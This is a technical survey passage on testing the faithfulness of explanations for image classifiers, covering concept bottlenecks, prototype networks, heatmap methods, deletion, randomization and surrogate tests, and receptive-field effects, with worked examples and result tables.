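Orthogonal features do not make two concepts independent. Suppose one species in a dataset has a yellow crown and a white wing bar, and no other species has either. One concept head detects the crown and has a mean feature of $(1,0)$, and another detects the wing bar and has a mean feature of $(0,1)$. BotCL's distinctiveness loss for this pair is 0, yet both scores are high for that species and low for every other bird. The scores would look the same if neither head detected its part and each used a different feature direction that happened to identify the species.

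The pull-away term would penalise this pair because the two heads output nearly the same values across the training images. But it would penalise them just as much if they were detecting the crown and the wing bar correctly. When two parts always appear together, the concept scores alone can't show whether the heads have learned the parts or the species.

Some losses reward concepts for correlating with the class. Chen and colleagues point out that ProtoPNet's separation cost penalises a prototype that also matches images of other classes. A red shoulder patch shared by two species is therefore a poor prototype for either, even if it is a good concept.

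BotCL's contrastive loss probably has a similar effect, although this is an inference from the formula that the researchers did not test. For two photographs of the same species, the loss is lower when their concept scores are similar, whatever is visible in each. If one sparrow's legs are hidden in the grass, the loss is still lower when that photograph gets the same leg score as the others. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), which uses both versions of BotCL for comparison, also describes the loss as encouraging distinct concept scores for different classes.

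Getting the hidden legs "right" may lower the loss very little. With 50 concepts and scores close to 0 or 1, changing the leg score reduces the product $\hat t^\top\hat t'$ from 50 to 48, and the sigmoid is practically flat in that range. The effect would be greater if two images of a species differed on about half of their concepts, as photographs of a male and a female might.

Pairs of different species put stronger pressure on the network. If two species have the same values for 40 of 50 concepts, counting any that both lack, the product is $40-10=30$ and the unweighted loss is about 30. To reduce the loss, the network has to make the two species' concept scores more different, even if the species look alike.

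CoAt-CBM's loss uses the class label directly. It raises the scores of all concepts listed for the species, even those the photograph doesn't show, and lowers the scores of visible features listed only for other species. Zhong and colleagues plotted the average score of every concept for each bird species. The plot was noisy without the loss, but with it, each species scored highest on its own concepts. They interpret this as better alignment between images and concepts. However, concept scores that simply encoded the species would produce the same pattern, and class labels cannot rule this out. This is one reason Yan and colleagues add losses based on annotated regions.

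## How faithfulness is tested, and why the tests disagree

A concept bottleneck can give a concept a sensible score for the wrong reason. *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that assigned a probability of 86.4% to "grey forehead" in a photograph of a bird. Grad-CAM traced that score to the bird's underside. Removing the head from the photograph lowered the probability only to 82.7%.

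Comparing the map with the forehead's position is a localization test, and cutting out the head is a removal test. Other researchers scramble a network to see whether the explanation changes, or try to rebuild the network's output from the explanation alone. Both tests of the grey forehead pointed to the same fault, but different tests often disagree.

### Localization tests

The pointing game counts a map as a hit if its brightest point lies inside the annotated region, and as a miss otherwise. Relevance mass accuracy, which some papers call the energy-based pointing game, is the share of the map's total brightness inside that region. Suppose annotators marked the first of four locations as the bird's head. The map $[6,1,0,0]$ is a hit, with a relevance mass accuracy of 6/7, or 86%. The map $[6,5,5,5]$ is also a hit, but its relevance mass accuracy is 29%, barely more than the 25% a uniform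 map would get.

Huang, Song and colleagues designed the Concept Trustworthiness Score for concepts about body parts in CUB. They crop each photograph to the bird, enlarge the concept map to the size of the photograph, and centre a box of 90 by 90 pixels on the map's brightest point. The concept passes if the annotated body part lies inside the box. The score is the pass rate, averaged over concepts:

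$$S=\frac1C\sum_{c}\frac{h_c}{n_c}.$$

Here $C$ is the number of concepts, $n_c$ is the number of images that show concept $c$, and $h_c$ is the number of those images in which the concept passes. The table gives the score as a percentage for two convolutional backbones and one vision transformer, Swin-S.

| Network | ResNet-18 | DenseNet-121 | Swin-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 22.6 | 24.6 | 11.7 |
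| Label-Free CBM | 29.5 | 31.6 | 12.0 |
| PCBM | 34.1 | 46.4 | 12.7 |
| Prototype-based bottleneck | 44.6 | 45.9 | 30.2 |
| The same, with three alignment losses | 62.8 | 70.2 | 42.4 |

The older designs did poorly. If the photographs were 224 pixels wide, as is usual for such networks, the box covers about 16% of the picture, so on Swin-S these designs did no better than a randomly placed box might.

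But the older networks don't produce maps, so the researchers generated maps for them with Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. When such a map misses the forehead, either the network relied on another part of the image or Grad-CAM++ highlighted the wrong place. The low scores on Swin-S could have either cause, because Swin-S is a transformer and Grad-CAM++ was made for convolutional networks.

The high scores in the last row also need care, because one of the alignment losses acts directly on the maps being scored. It uses no annotated positions, but it pulls together the map centres of concepts about the same body part and pushes the others apart. A removal test gives more independent support. When Huang and colleagues blacked out the relevant body parts, the network with the alignment losses became much less accurate at predicting the corresponding concepts, as expected if it had relied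 on those parts.

*SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), which presents a new heatmap method, notes that in all these tests even a faithful map scores poorly if the classifier relies on an object's surroundings. A low score for a map of the whole class could therefore mean that the map correctly exposed a classifier that uses the background. This matters less for a concept such as "grey forehead", because a highlight on the belly is a problem whether the network or the map is at fault.

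### Removal tests

Removal tests need no annotations. In the deletion test, researchers remove patches from the image, starting with the ones the map ranks highest, and record the class probability after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve. If $x_{-i}$ is the image without its $i$ highest-ranked patches, and there are $n$ patches in all, the area is roughly

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_c(x_{-i}).$$

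A smaller area is better. If four removals take the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the area is 0.15. If a different map takes it to 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the area is 0.45, because removing what that map ranked highest lowered the probability less.

The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked patches first, so a larger area under the probability curve is better. Iterative removal of features (IROF) divides the image into regions of similar pixels and removes them one by one, starting with the region that has the highest average value on the map. Its score is higher when the probability falls faster.

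Average drop and average increase, which Zhang and colleagues used for SL-CBM, need only one masked image per picture. Average drop divides each fall in probability by the original probability, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 counts as 25%. Average increase counts any rise in probability, however small, so a mask that hides one slightly distracting pixel scores as a full success. *SVD-Fusion CAM* omits both measures because of a flaw that earlier researchers identified.

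#### What goes in the hole

Images have no natural value for a missing patch, so a test that removes one must fill the gap with something. According to *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026), researchers usually use zeros for deletion and a blurred copy of the image for insertion. A network trained on natural photographs has rarely seen a bird with black squares on it, so its confidence may fall because the squares are strange, whatever they cover.

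*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* measured how much the filling matters, using a vision transformer that classified breast MRI scans. The table shows the area under the deletion curve for random removal and for three heatmap methods. Attention masking makes the transformer ignore the removed patches.

| Order of removal | Black patches | Darkest value in the scan | White patches | Attention masking |
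|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

All three methods did about as well as random removal with black patches, but clearly better than random with attention masking. Someone who used only black patches would have concluded that the heatmaps were worthless. The order of the top two methods also changes with the filling, but the differences between them are well within the confidence intervals.

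Attention masking looks like the best choice for a transformer. But a standard convolution needs a value at every position, so tests of convolutional networks usually have to fill the removed region with other values.

HiResCAM came last of the three under every filling. Its proof of exactness doesn't apply here, because this network was a transformer.

Møller and colleagues train a second network to draw maps that maximize the area under the insertion curve. The maps also did well on other measures, which is reassuring. But a method trained with a particular filling can learn how the classifier reacts to that filling, so its score is weaker evidence of faithfulness than the same score from a method that was not trained on the test.

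#### The brain-scan study

Akter and colleagues used both kinds of test in their brain-tumour study. They trained a ResNet-50 with and without a consistency penalty on its Grad-CAM maps, using 3,064 MRI slices of three types of tumour from 233 patients.

| Measure | Ordinary training | With consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game (higher is better) | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Relevance mass (higher) | 11.17% | 18.01% |
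| Insertion (higher) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region removal, IROF (higher) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The changes in insertion and deletion scores were smaller than the typical variation between the study's five train-test splits, so neither is clear evidence of a real change on its own. The gain in the pointing game was about twice that variation. These results suggest that the maps moved towards the tumours, but they don't show whether the maps became more faithful.

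The averages also hide differences between tumour types. For gliomas, insertion rose from 0.81 to 0.92 while IROF fell from 0.42 to 0.39. For meningiomas, insertion fell from 0.96 to 0.90 while IROF rose from 0.44 to 0.53. The new training therefore looks better for gliomas when judged by insertion and for meningiomas when judged by IROF, although the results for single tumour types varied even more between splits.

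An accurate map of this network may not highlight the tumour. Earlier researchers had found that the tumour type in this dataset is predictable from information outside the tumour, such as the anatomy visible in the chosen slice. With ordinary training, the network classified about 95% of pituitary tumours correctly, yet the brightest point of its map fell inside the tumour only 7% of the time. Grad-CAM may have failed on these images, or the network may have been using the rest of the slice. If it was using the rest of the slice, a map that highlighted the tumour would look better but misrepresent the basis for the prediction.

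#### Removing concepts instead of pixels

Researchers can also delete concepts from inside the network. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) removes the concepts that contribute most to a prediction and compares the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing random concepts that also contributed positively. Removing the top concepts reduced accuracy substantially more. This is a demanding comparison, because each prediction depends on only about ten candidate concepts. But if a classifier adds up concept contributions, removing the largest ones has to lower the class score most. The test then shows how concentrated the evidence is, but provides little evidence that the concepts' names describe what they detect.

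Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that deletion is an unreliable test of concept explanations, partly because it is unclear how to delete one concept without affecting others. Suppose a feature vector is the sum of two concepts with directions $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, which gives $(1.6,0.8)$. Subtracting the second concept leaves $(1,0)$, which still has a response of 0.6 in the deleted direction. Removing that response as well gives $(0.64,-0.48)$, but this cuts the response in the first direction from 1.6 to 0.64.

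Their other objection is that deletion can produce inputs or internal activations unlike any that occur in practice, and a highly nonlinear network may respond to them unpredictably. Kumar and Ahuja cite an attack in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its reliance on undesirable features. An explanation method that used such inputs would miss that reliance.

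An earlier version of the paper, *Towards Spatially-Aware and Optimally Faithful Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar, Dalal and Ahuja, 2025), tested both objections on a ResNet-50. For one photograph of a face, the researchers deleted 12 concepts in the same order using different deletion methods. The probability of "face" fell fastest when they set the features to zero and more slowly when they replaced them with average features, so the same explanation looked faithful or unfaithful depending on the deletion method. In a larger experiment, for two of three ways of finding concepts, an automatic detector flagged more of the altered activations as abnormal as the deletions went on.

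The single photograph is weak evidence, but the argument doesn't really depend on it. The objections are weaker near the end of a network. The earlier paper concedes that unusual activations matter less when only a linear layer follows, because a linear layer applies the same weights to every input. In a concept bottleneck with a linear classifier, setting a concept score to zero removes exactly that concept's term from the sum. The problem arises when a test instead deletes the pixels or features that produced the score.

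### Randomization tests

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a minimum requirement: if a network's weights change, its explanation should change too. They replace the trained weights with random ones and compare the new heatmap with the original. The weights can be replaced all at once, cumulatively from one layer to the next, or in a single layer while the others stay trained. A related test trains the network on shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, lists the usual ways of comparing the maps, including rank correlation and a measure of structural similarity between images. If the maps barely change, the method is probably tracing edges in the image and can't help anyone understand the network.

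The original study found that some popular methods failed, including guided backpropagation, which follows gradients back to the pixels but keeps only positive signals. Later work showed that the result depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed with these images because its map of the trained network highlighted the relevant object and its map of a random network did not. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) adds that the result also depends on how researchers treat negative values. Integrated gradients, another heatmap method, failed when researchers discarded the signs of its values and passed when they kept them.

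Passing the test is also weak evidence of faithfulness. In the Grad-CAM example with one channel, the map was brightest on the bird although the whole score came from the background. New final weights with a positive average would leave the rescaled map unchanged, so Grad-CAM would fail the test. In a network with hundreds of channels, new weights would mix the channels differently and change the map, so Grad-CAM would pass despite making the same averaging error.

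For concept bottlenecks, researchers can randomize the concepts instead. Random directions supported nearly the same accuracy as named ones, so accuracy does not show whether the concepts are meaningful. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes a stricter test for images whose true concepts are known, which replaces the trained classifier with the correct rule for turning concepts into classes. On artificial pictures of shapes in 36 classes, one bottleneck that learned its concepts from an object detector's labels reached 100% accuracy with its own classifier. With the correct rule, accuracy fell to 4%, close to the roughly 3% expected from guessing, which shows that the trained classifier had relied on scores that did not measure the concepts they were named after.

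### Surrogate tests

As an alternative to deletion, Kumar and Ahuja leave the image unchanged and try to compute the network's output from the explanation, using a formula called a surrogate. If the surrogate reproduces the output for every image, the explanation is completely faithful by their definition.

The surrogate has to be simple, they argue, because it stands for the mental arithmetic that a person would do to get from the explanation to the prediction. Theirs, SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), is a weighted sum. For a network that pools its feature map into one vector $h$, the rebuilt score of class $i$ is

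$$\hat y_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_{i,k}\,P(h;V_i)_k,$$

up to a constant. $V_i$ contains the $K$ concept directions for the class, $P$ measures how strongly $h$ expresses each one, and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is the importance that the explanation assigns to concept $k$.

The feature map with four locations has the pooled vector $(1,1)$. With weights of 2 for yellow and −1 for stripes, the network's class score is 1. An explanation with both concepts and these weights reproduces the score exactly. Leaving out stripes gives 2, and keeping both concepts but dropping the minus sign gives 3.

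SURF measures the error in two ways. One is the average absolute difference between the true and rebuilt class scores, over all classes. The other converts the scores to probabilities and takes half the total difference:

$$\text{SURF}_{\text{EMD}}=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{x}\sum_i|p_i-\hat p_i|,$$

where $N$ is the number of images. If the network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the surrogate gives 0.6 and 0.4, the error is 0.3. The maximum is 1. Class scores vary in scale from network to network, which makes the first measure hard to interpret, while probabilities can hide large errors on unlikely classes.

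#### A check on the measures themselves

Kumar and Ahuja made a set of explanations whose faithfulness is known in advance, because none existed. Their perfect explanation consists of the weights of the network's final layer. They then randomized the importances, and then the concepts too. A sound measure should give worse scores at each step.

SURF was compared with measures from two earlier concept methods, ICE and ConceptSHAP. ICE's measure rebuilds the feature vector from the concepts and runs it through the network's last layer. ConceptSHAP's measure trains a small neural network, with about a million parameters, to rebuild the vector. The table gives the probability error for a ResNet-50 trained on Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, and, in brackets, the share of images that kept the same top class.

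| Explanation | ICE's measure | ConceptSHAP's measure | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.000 (100%) | 0.865 (9.0%) | 0.000 (100%) |
| Random importances | 0.000 (100%) | 0.865 (9.0%) | 0.862 (97.5%) |
| Random concepts and importances | 0.882 (3.3%) | 0.125 (97.6%) | 0.883 (1.3%) |

ICE's measure gave a perfect score to an explanation with random importances, because it doesn't use the importances. ConceptSHAP's measure rated a completely random explanation far above a perfect one. Only SURF ranked all three explanations in the right order.

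SURF had an advantage here. Its formula has the same form as the layer that defines the perfect explanation, so it was almost certain to pass the first row, and it uses the importances that the second row scrambles. The check is therefore stronger evidence that the older measures are broken than that SURF is right. It also shows that matching the network's top class is weak evidence of faithfulness. With random importances, the surrogate still chose the network's class 97.5% of the time, although its probabilities were almost entirely wrong.

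#### What the benchmark found

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven post-hoc concept methods on the same network, with five concepts per class:

| Method | Probability error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |

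They conclude that none of the methods is faithful. The completely random explanation has an error of 0.883. CRAFT and ConceptSHAP have almost the same error, and CDISCO has a larger one. MCD and HU-MCD, which describe a concept by several directions instead of one, do better, but partly because of a remainder term that has no meaning to show a user. On two other tasks, the sparse autoencoder estimated a vision transformer's predictions of people's ages with an average error of 3.67 years, compared with 32.6 years for CDISCO, and MCD was best at reproducing a MobileNetV2's predictions of facial attributes.

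The verdict on CRAFT seems harsh. Like most of these methods, CRAFT finds the concepts for a class using only images of that class. Its explanation of the astronaut on the moon was meant to show why the network answered "shovel". SURF also requires every other class's concepts to predict that class's score on the same picture. Kumar and Ahuja give this as one reason for the large errors. Whether it is a fault depends on whether the explanation was meant to cover the classes the network didn't choose.

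All seven methods explain networks that have already been trained. Kumar and Ahuja exempt designs with built-in explanations, including ProtoPNet, arguing that merging the explanation with the model removes the need for a faithfulness check. They are right about the last step of an additive bottleneck, where the concept scores and class weights rebuild the class scores exactly, so SURF would measure no error. But SURF examines only that step. The bottleneck that found a grey forehead in a bird's belly also had a built-in explanation, and its fault lay between the image and the concept score. Jacovi and Goldberg's demand that built-in explanations be tested like any others still applies to that earlier stage.

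### Why the verdicts differ

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that many of the disagreements between tests will remain even as the tests become more precise. They analyse eight criteria and prove that three common ones can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

Two of these start from the features that an explanation selects. Comprehensiveness is how much the model's score falls when those features are removed, and a large fall is good. Sufficiency is how much the score falls when only those features are kept, and a small fall is good.

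Faithfulness tests can conflict. Suppose a bird classifier uses maximum pooling, and its class score is the highest "red wing" value in the picture plus half the highest "beak" value. A photograph shows two equally clear red wings and a beak, each with a value of 1, so the score is 1.5. One explanation highlights the left wing and another highlights the beak.

| Highlighted part | Score with only this part | Score without this part |
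|---|---|---|
| Left wing | 1 | 1.5 |
| Beak | 0.5 | 1 |

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are both measured exactly here, but they rank the two explanations differently. The wing ranks higher on sufficiency because it preserves more of the score, but the beak ranks higher on comprehensiveness because removing the left wing changes nothing while the right one is still visible.

The third criterion, infidelity, applies to explanations that give every feature a number. It measures how well those numbers predict the change in the score when the input changes:

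$$\mathbb E_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $\phi$ contains the explanation's numbers, $s$ is the model's score and $I$ is a random change to the input $x$. Lower infidelity is better. In the example, covering either wing alone doesn't change the score, so each wing should get 0. Covering both lowers the score by 1, so their numbers should add up to 1. No map can satisfy both conditions, so under maximum pooling even the best possible map has some infidelity.

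Shanklin and colleagues argue that the tests disagree because the explanation doesn't specify what it claims. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and only a definite claim can be accurate. A highlighted wing could mean that the prediction depends on the wing, that the wing is enough for the prediction, or that the wing contributes a certain amount. The highlight doesn't show which, so whoever picks the test also picks the claim. Shanklin and colleagues recommend choosing the claim that fits the explanation's use and defending that choice. They apply this approach to the notices that US lenders must send to rejected applicants, where the law helps determine what the stated reasons must mean.

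Their analysis covers feature scores and selected features, but it extends easily to concept maps. A birdwatcher who wants to correct a concept needs to know that the prediction depends on it. Someone worried about backgrounds needs to know that the prediction holds when the image changes outside the highlight, which is closer to what Sacha and colleagues test in prototype networks. The most specific claim is that the values of a combined map with mean pooling add up to the class score.

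#### Different concepts, different verdicts

*ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) applied several criteria to the same three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc. It used 40 retinal photographs from four datasets. One set of concept responses came from MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images, and the other came from a vision-language model that answered a fixed prompt.

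For each photograph, the researchers made 50 copies with different regions blacked out and recorded how each concept response changed. Attribution accuracy measures whether the regions that influenced a concept were the medically relevant ones. They define faithfulness as the correlation between how much of the concept's evidence a copy lost and how much the response changed. The table gives the range across the four datasets.

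| Concept and criterion | MedSAM | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
| Vessels, attribution accuracy | 0.69–0.78 | 0.50–0.65 |
| Vessels, faithfulness | 0.13–0.50 | 0.58–0.71 |
| Lesions, attribution accuracy | 0.40–0.73 | 0.48–0.57 |
| Lesions, faithfulness | 0.41–0.62 | 0.18–0.45 |

For vessels, MedSAM scores higher on location and the vision-language model scores higher on faithfulness, but for lesions MedSAM is the more faithful of the two. A third criterion, stability, measures whether the explanation stays the same after a date or hospital logo is added to the picture. Adding a logo hardly changed MedSAM's optic-disc explanations in three of the four datasets (overlaps of 0.91 to 0.99), but its vessel explanations had overlaps of only 0.25 to 0.43.

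The audit's settings also affect the result. ConceptSMILE gives more weight to altered pictures that are closer to the original, and it compares two measures of closeness. On one dataset, switching measures reduced the vision-language model's attribution accuracy for vessels from 0.55 to 0.05.

The exact figures are not very reliable because each dataset had only ten photographs. Neither model is a classifier with concept heads. The vessel test may also be too easy. The researchers divided each photograph into only about seven regions, and nearly every region contains some vessels because they spread across most of the retina. A model whose response weakened as more of the photograph was blacked out could therefore get a high faithfulness score for vessels without locating any.

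## Why a highlighted region may not be the region the network used

The highlight a user sees is much finer than the map behind it. Each value in ProtoPNet's 7 by 7 maps stands for a square of 32 by 32 pixels in the photograph. Turning those 49 values into a smooth highlight takes extra steps that play no part in the prediction. These steps can place the highlight on the wrong part of the image even when the map accounts exactly for the score.

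### From 49 numbers to a highlight

ProtoPNet's software enlarges the map by bicubic interpolation, which fits smooth curves through the known values to fill in the pixels between them. It then draws the smallest box that contains the highest 5% of the enlarged values. Sacha and colleagues use the highest 10%. ProtoTree sets every location except the best match to zero before enlarging the map.

The network did not compute the filled-in values, although they look like measurements. If the yellow map $[3,1,0,0]$ were enlarged by linear interpolation, the value halfway between the first two locations would be 2. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) warn in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that the smoothness of the enlarged map leads non-experts to believe that the method has estimated the importance of every pixel. Drawing a box adds another problem, because the smallest box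 around two distant locations with almost equal scores also contains everything between them.

A more serious problem is that enlargement may put values over the wrong part of the photograph. It puts the value from the top-left location over the top-left square, which is correct only if the feature vector at that location depends on the pixels in that square and no others. Carmichael and colleagues point out that the procedure ignores the network's architecture. If a layer swapped the rows and columns of the feature map, the scores would belong to different parts of the picture, but the software would still place them according to their position in the map.

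Recent work still assumes that the location of a score in the feature map shows which part of the image produced it. *OPAL* takes each concept score from a single location and calls the corresponding image patch the "exact evidence" for it. *Prototypes of the Mind* (2026), which predicts the activity of brain areas from pictures, enlarges an 8 by 8 map and reads it as showing which image regions contribute most. A score can come from a single location in the feature map, but that doesn't mean the patch of pixels under that location is its exact source.

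### How far one location reaches

The receptive field grows because every layer combines neighbouring locations of the layer before. In a network with three layers of 3×3 filters and a stride of 1, meaning the filters move one location at a time, each location in the first layer depends on a square 3 pixels wide. Each location in the second layer combines a 3×3 block of first-layer locations, which together cover a square 5 pixels wide. In the third layer the width is 7 pixels.

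With a stride of 2, the filter moves two steps at a time and the grid halves in width and height. First-layer locations are now 2 pixels apart, so three of them span $3+2\times2=7$ pixels. Second-layer locations are 4 pixels apart, so three of them span $7+2\times4=15$. The widths are therefore 3, 7 and 15 instead of 3, 5 and 7. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the general formula for a network with $L$ layers in a single chain:

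$$r=1+\sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i,$$

where $k_l$ is the width of the filter in layer $l$ and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$.

After the three layers with stride 2, neighbouring locations are 8 pixels apart, so an enlarged map shows each location as a square of 8 by 8 pixels. But the value at each location depends on 15 by 15 pixels, and 161 of those 225 pixels lie outside the square.

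Real networks are far deeper. According to Araujo and colleagues, the receptive field at the last feature map is 212 pixels wide in an older VGG-16, 483 in a standard ResNet-50, 1,027 in a ResNet-101 and 1,507 in a ResNet-152. In the ResNet-50, even the field of a corner location covers an entire photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Among the networks they compared, accuracy on ImageNet rose roughly with the logarithm of this width, so designers have had a reason to let it grow, although the networks also differed in many other ways.

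Carmichael and colleagues found that most of the backbones in earlier prototype networks had a mean receptive field of 100% of the image. The smallest mean receptive field, that of a VGG-19, was about 70%. A box around 5% of the image is therefore no evidence that the other 95% had no effect.

### Pixels that can matter and pixels that do

The figure of 483 pixels is the theoretical receptive field, which includes every pixel that could have any influence. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the pixels with appreciable influence usually occupy a much smaller area, called the effective receptive field.

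A central pixel has more paths to the output than one near the edge. With three layers of width 3 and stride 1, the seven pixels in a row have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so the central pixel has 49 paths and a corner pixel has one. If all weights are equal, the middle 3 by 3 block has about half of the total influence, although it contains only 9 of the 49 pixels.

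Luo and colleagues prove, for simplified networks, that the influence approaches a bell curve as layers are added. The curve's width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical field grows linearly, so the effective field takes up a shrinking share of the theoretical one. Larger strides widen the effective field, the shortcut connections in a ResNet narrow it, and training tends to widen it.

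This makes enlargement a better guess than the theoretical figures suggest, because the pixels under a location probably count for more than distant ones. But the bell curve describes an average. Luo and colleagues measure influence by how much the output responds to a tiny change in a pixel, and *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) has to add up such responses over a large amount of data to get a clean picture of the field. In a particular photograph, a bird could still strongly affect the feature vector of a location over the branches beside it. Checking whether it does requires changing the distant pixels.

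### Changing only the pixels outside the box

Sacha and colleagues built their benchmark around this test. They define spatial misalignment as the most that a prototype's similarity map can change when only pixels outside the highlighted region are altered. This change would be zero if the highlight were right.

Nobody can try every alteration, so the benchmark searches for a bad one. For each test image, it finds the prototype with the highest activation and draws the usual box. It then computes how each pixel outside the box affects that activation, nudges those pixels in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this 40 times under a limit on the total change. The pixels inside the box stay as they were. Four measurements compare the two images:

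- Location change is one minus the IoU of the boxes before and after.
- Activation change is the relative fall in the prototype's highest similarity. A fall from 4 to 1 counts as 75%.
- Rank change is the number of additional prototypes from other classes that now have a higher activation than the original one.
- Accuracy change is the fall in classification accuracy.

The table shows results for four prototype networks with a ResNet-34 backbone on CUB, averaged over three training runs. TesNet and ProtoPool are successors of ProtoPNet. The second row for each network gives the version the researchers judged best after adding a training loss and a kind of masking as remedies.

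| Network | Training | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Standard | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4% → 68.2% |
| | Loss and masking | 8.5% | 1.7% | 1.6 | 76.5% → 74.0% |
| TesNet | Standard | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6% → 75.8% |
| | Masking only | 9.0% | 0.1% | 0.4 | 82.6% → 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | Standard | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8% → 76.0% |
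| | Loss and masking | 30.0% | 8.4% | 4.1 | 81.2% → 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | Standard | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5% → 70.4% |
| | Loss and masking | 20.7% | 1.7% | 6.2 | 82.9% → 78.0% |

All four standard networks failed the test to some extent. ProtoPNet's strongest activation fell by almost a quarter, although nothing inside the box had changed. Its location change of 24% is equivalent to every box sliding sideways by about 14% of its width, so the typical box moved only a little. ProtoTree's activations fell by only 6.5%, but its accuracy fell by 12 points.

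These figures show that the activation depends on pixels outside the box, so the box doesn't contain all the evidence. They don't show how much an ordinary change of background would matter, because the search looks for the most harmful change.

Comparing activation changes between networks is less safe, because networks can compute similarity differently. ProtoPNet's similarity peaks steeply near an exact match, so doubling a distance from 0.02 to 0.04 lowers it by 17%, from 3.93 to 3.26. TesNet's similarity has no such peak, because it projects the feature vector onto the prototype. Sacha and colleagues suspect that this explains most of TesNet's good results, since removing two of its special training losses made little difference. If they are right, TesNet's feature vectors may depend on distant pixels about as much as ProtoPNet's do, and its similarity scores may change less when those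 vectors change.

#### Training the network to ignore the rest

The first remedy, the alignment loss, runs each training image through the network twice. The first pass gives the similarity map $s$ for a randomly chosen prototype of the correct class. The software then blacks out everything except the most activated region, and the second pass gives a new map $\bar s$. The loss is the distance between the two:

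$$L_{\text{align}}=\|s-\bar s\|_2.$$

For example, if blacking out the surroundings turned $[3,1,0,0]$ into $[2,1,0,0]$, the loss would be 1. The second pass increases training time by about 40%.

The other remedy, masking augmentation, requires almost no extra computation. In half of the training images, it alters one to six random rectangles, each 10% to 50% of the image's width and height, by filling them with grey, replacing them with random noise, or adding noise to them.

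On ProtoPNet, the loss alone at its highest weight reduced the activation change from 23.7% to 2.9%, but the location change only to 18.3%. Masking alone reduced the activation change to 5.0% and the location change to 16.7%, and also raised accuracy on unaltered images by about two points. Using masking and the loss together gave the best results on both measures. For TesNet, adding the loss to masking brought no clear benefit, and ProtoPool hardly improved under any combination. The results also depend on the data. On Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of 196 car models, masking alone left ProtoPNet's activation change almost the same (28.3%, compared with 28.4%), while masking with the loss reduced it to 1.3%.

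The standard ProtoPNet had an activation change of only 7.0% on CUB when it used a VGG-16 instead of a ResNet-34. Sacha and colleagues attribute this to the VGG's narrower receptive field, which is consistent with the calculated receptive field sizes.

The improvements are large but may have more than one cause. Training on images with covered patches may make a network less sensitive to any kind of disturbance, anywhere in the image. The benchmark never alters the pixels inside the box for comparison, so it can't distinguish a network that has learned to use the highlighted region from one that has become less sensitive to disturbances in general.

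### When the highlight lands on the background

Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, changed how the patch was drawn without changing the networks. They compared enlarging the similarity map with two methods that trace the similarity score back through the layers to the pixels. SmoothGrad averages the score's gradient over noisy copies of the image. They used ten copies and multiplied the average by the pixel values. Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP) divides the score among the inputs of each layer in turn, working back to the image.

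Their deletion test stops at 2% of the image and tracks the similarity at the original location instead of the class probability. Lower scores are better, and a score of 200 means that the deletions had no effect. They also counted the patches that appeared to lie on the background, which were those with less than 5% of their highlighted pixels on the bird. The table gives the results for ProtoTree with a ResNet-50 on uncropped CUB photographs.

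| Measure | Enlargement | SmoothGrad × image | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion score, prototypes | 196 | 181 | 153 |
| Deletion score, test patches | 190 | 164 | 130 |
| Prototypes on the background | 35.4% | 8.7% | 0.5% |
| Test patches on the background | 51.9% | 14.5% | 0.5% |

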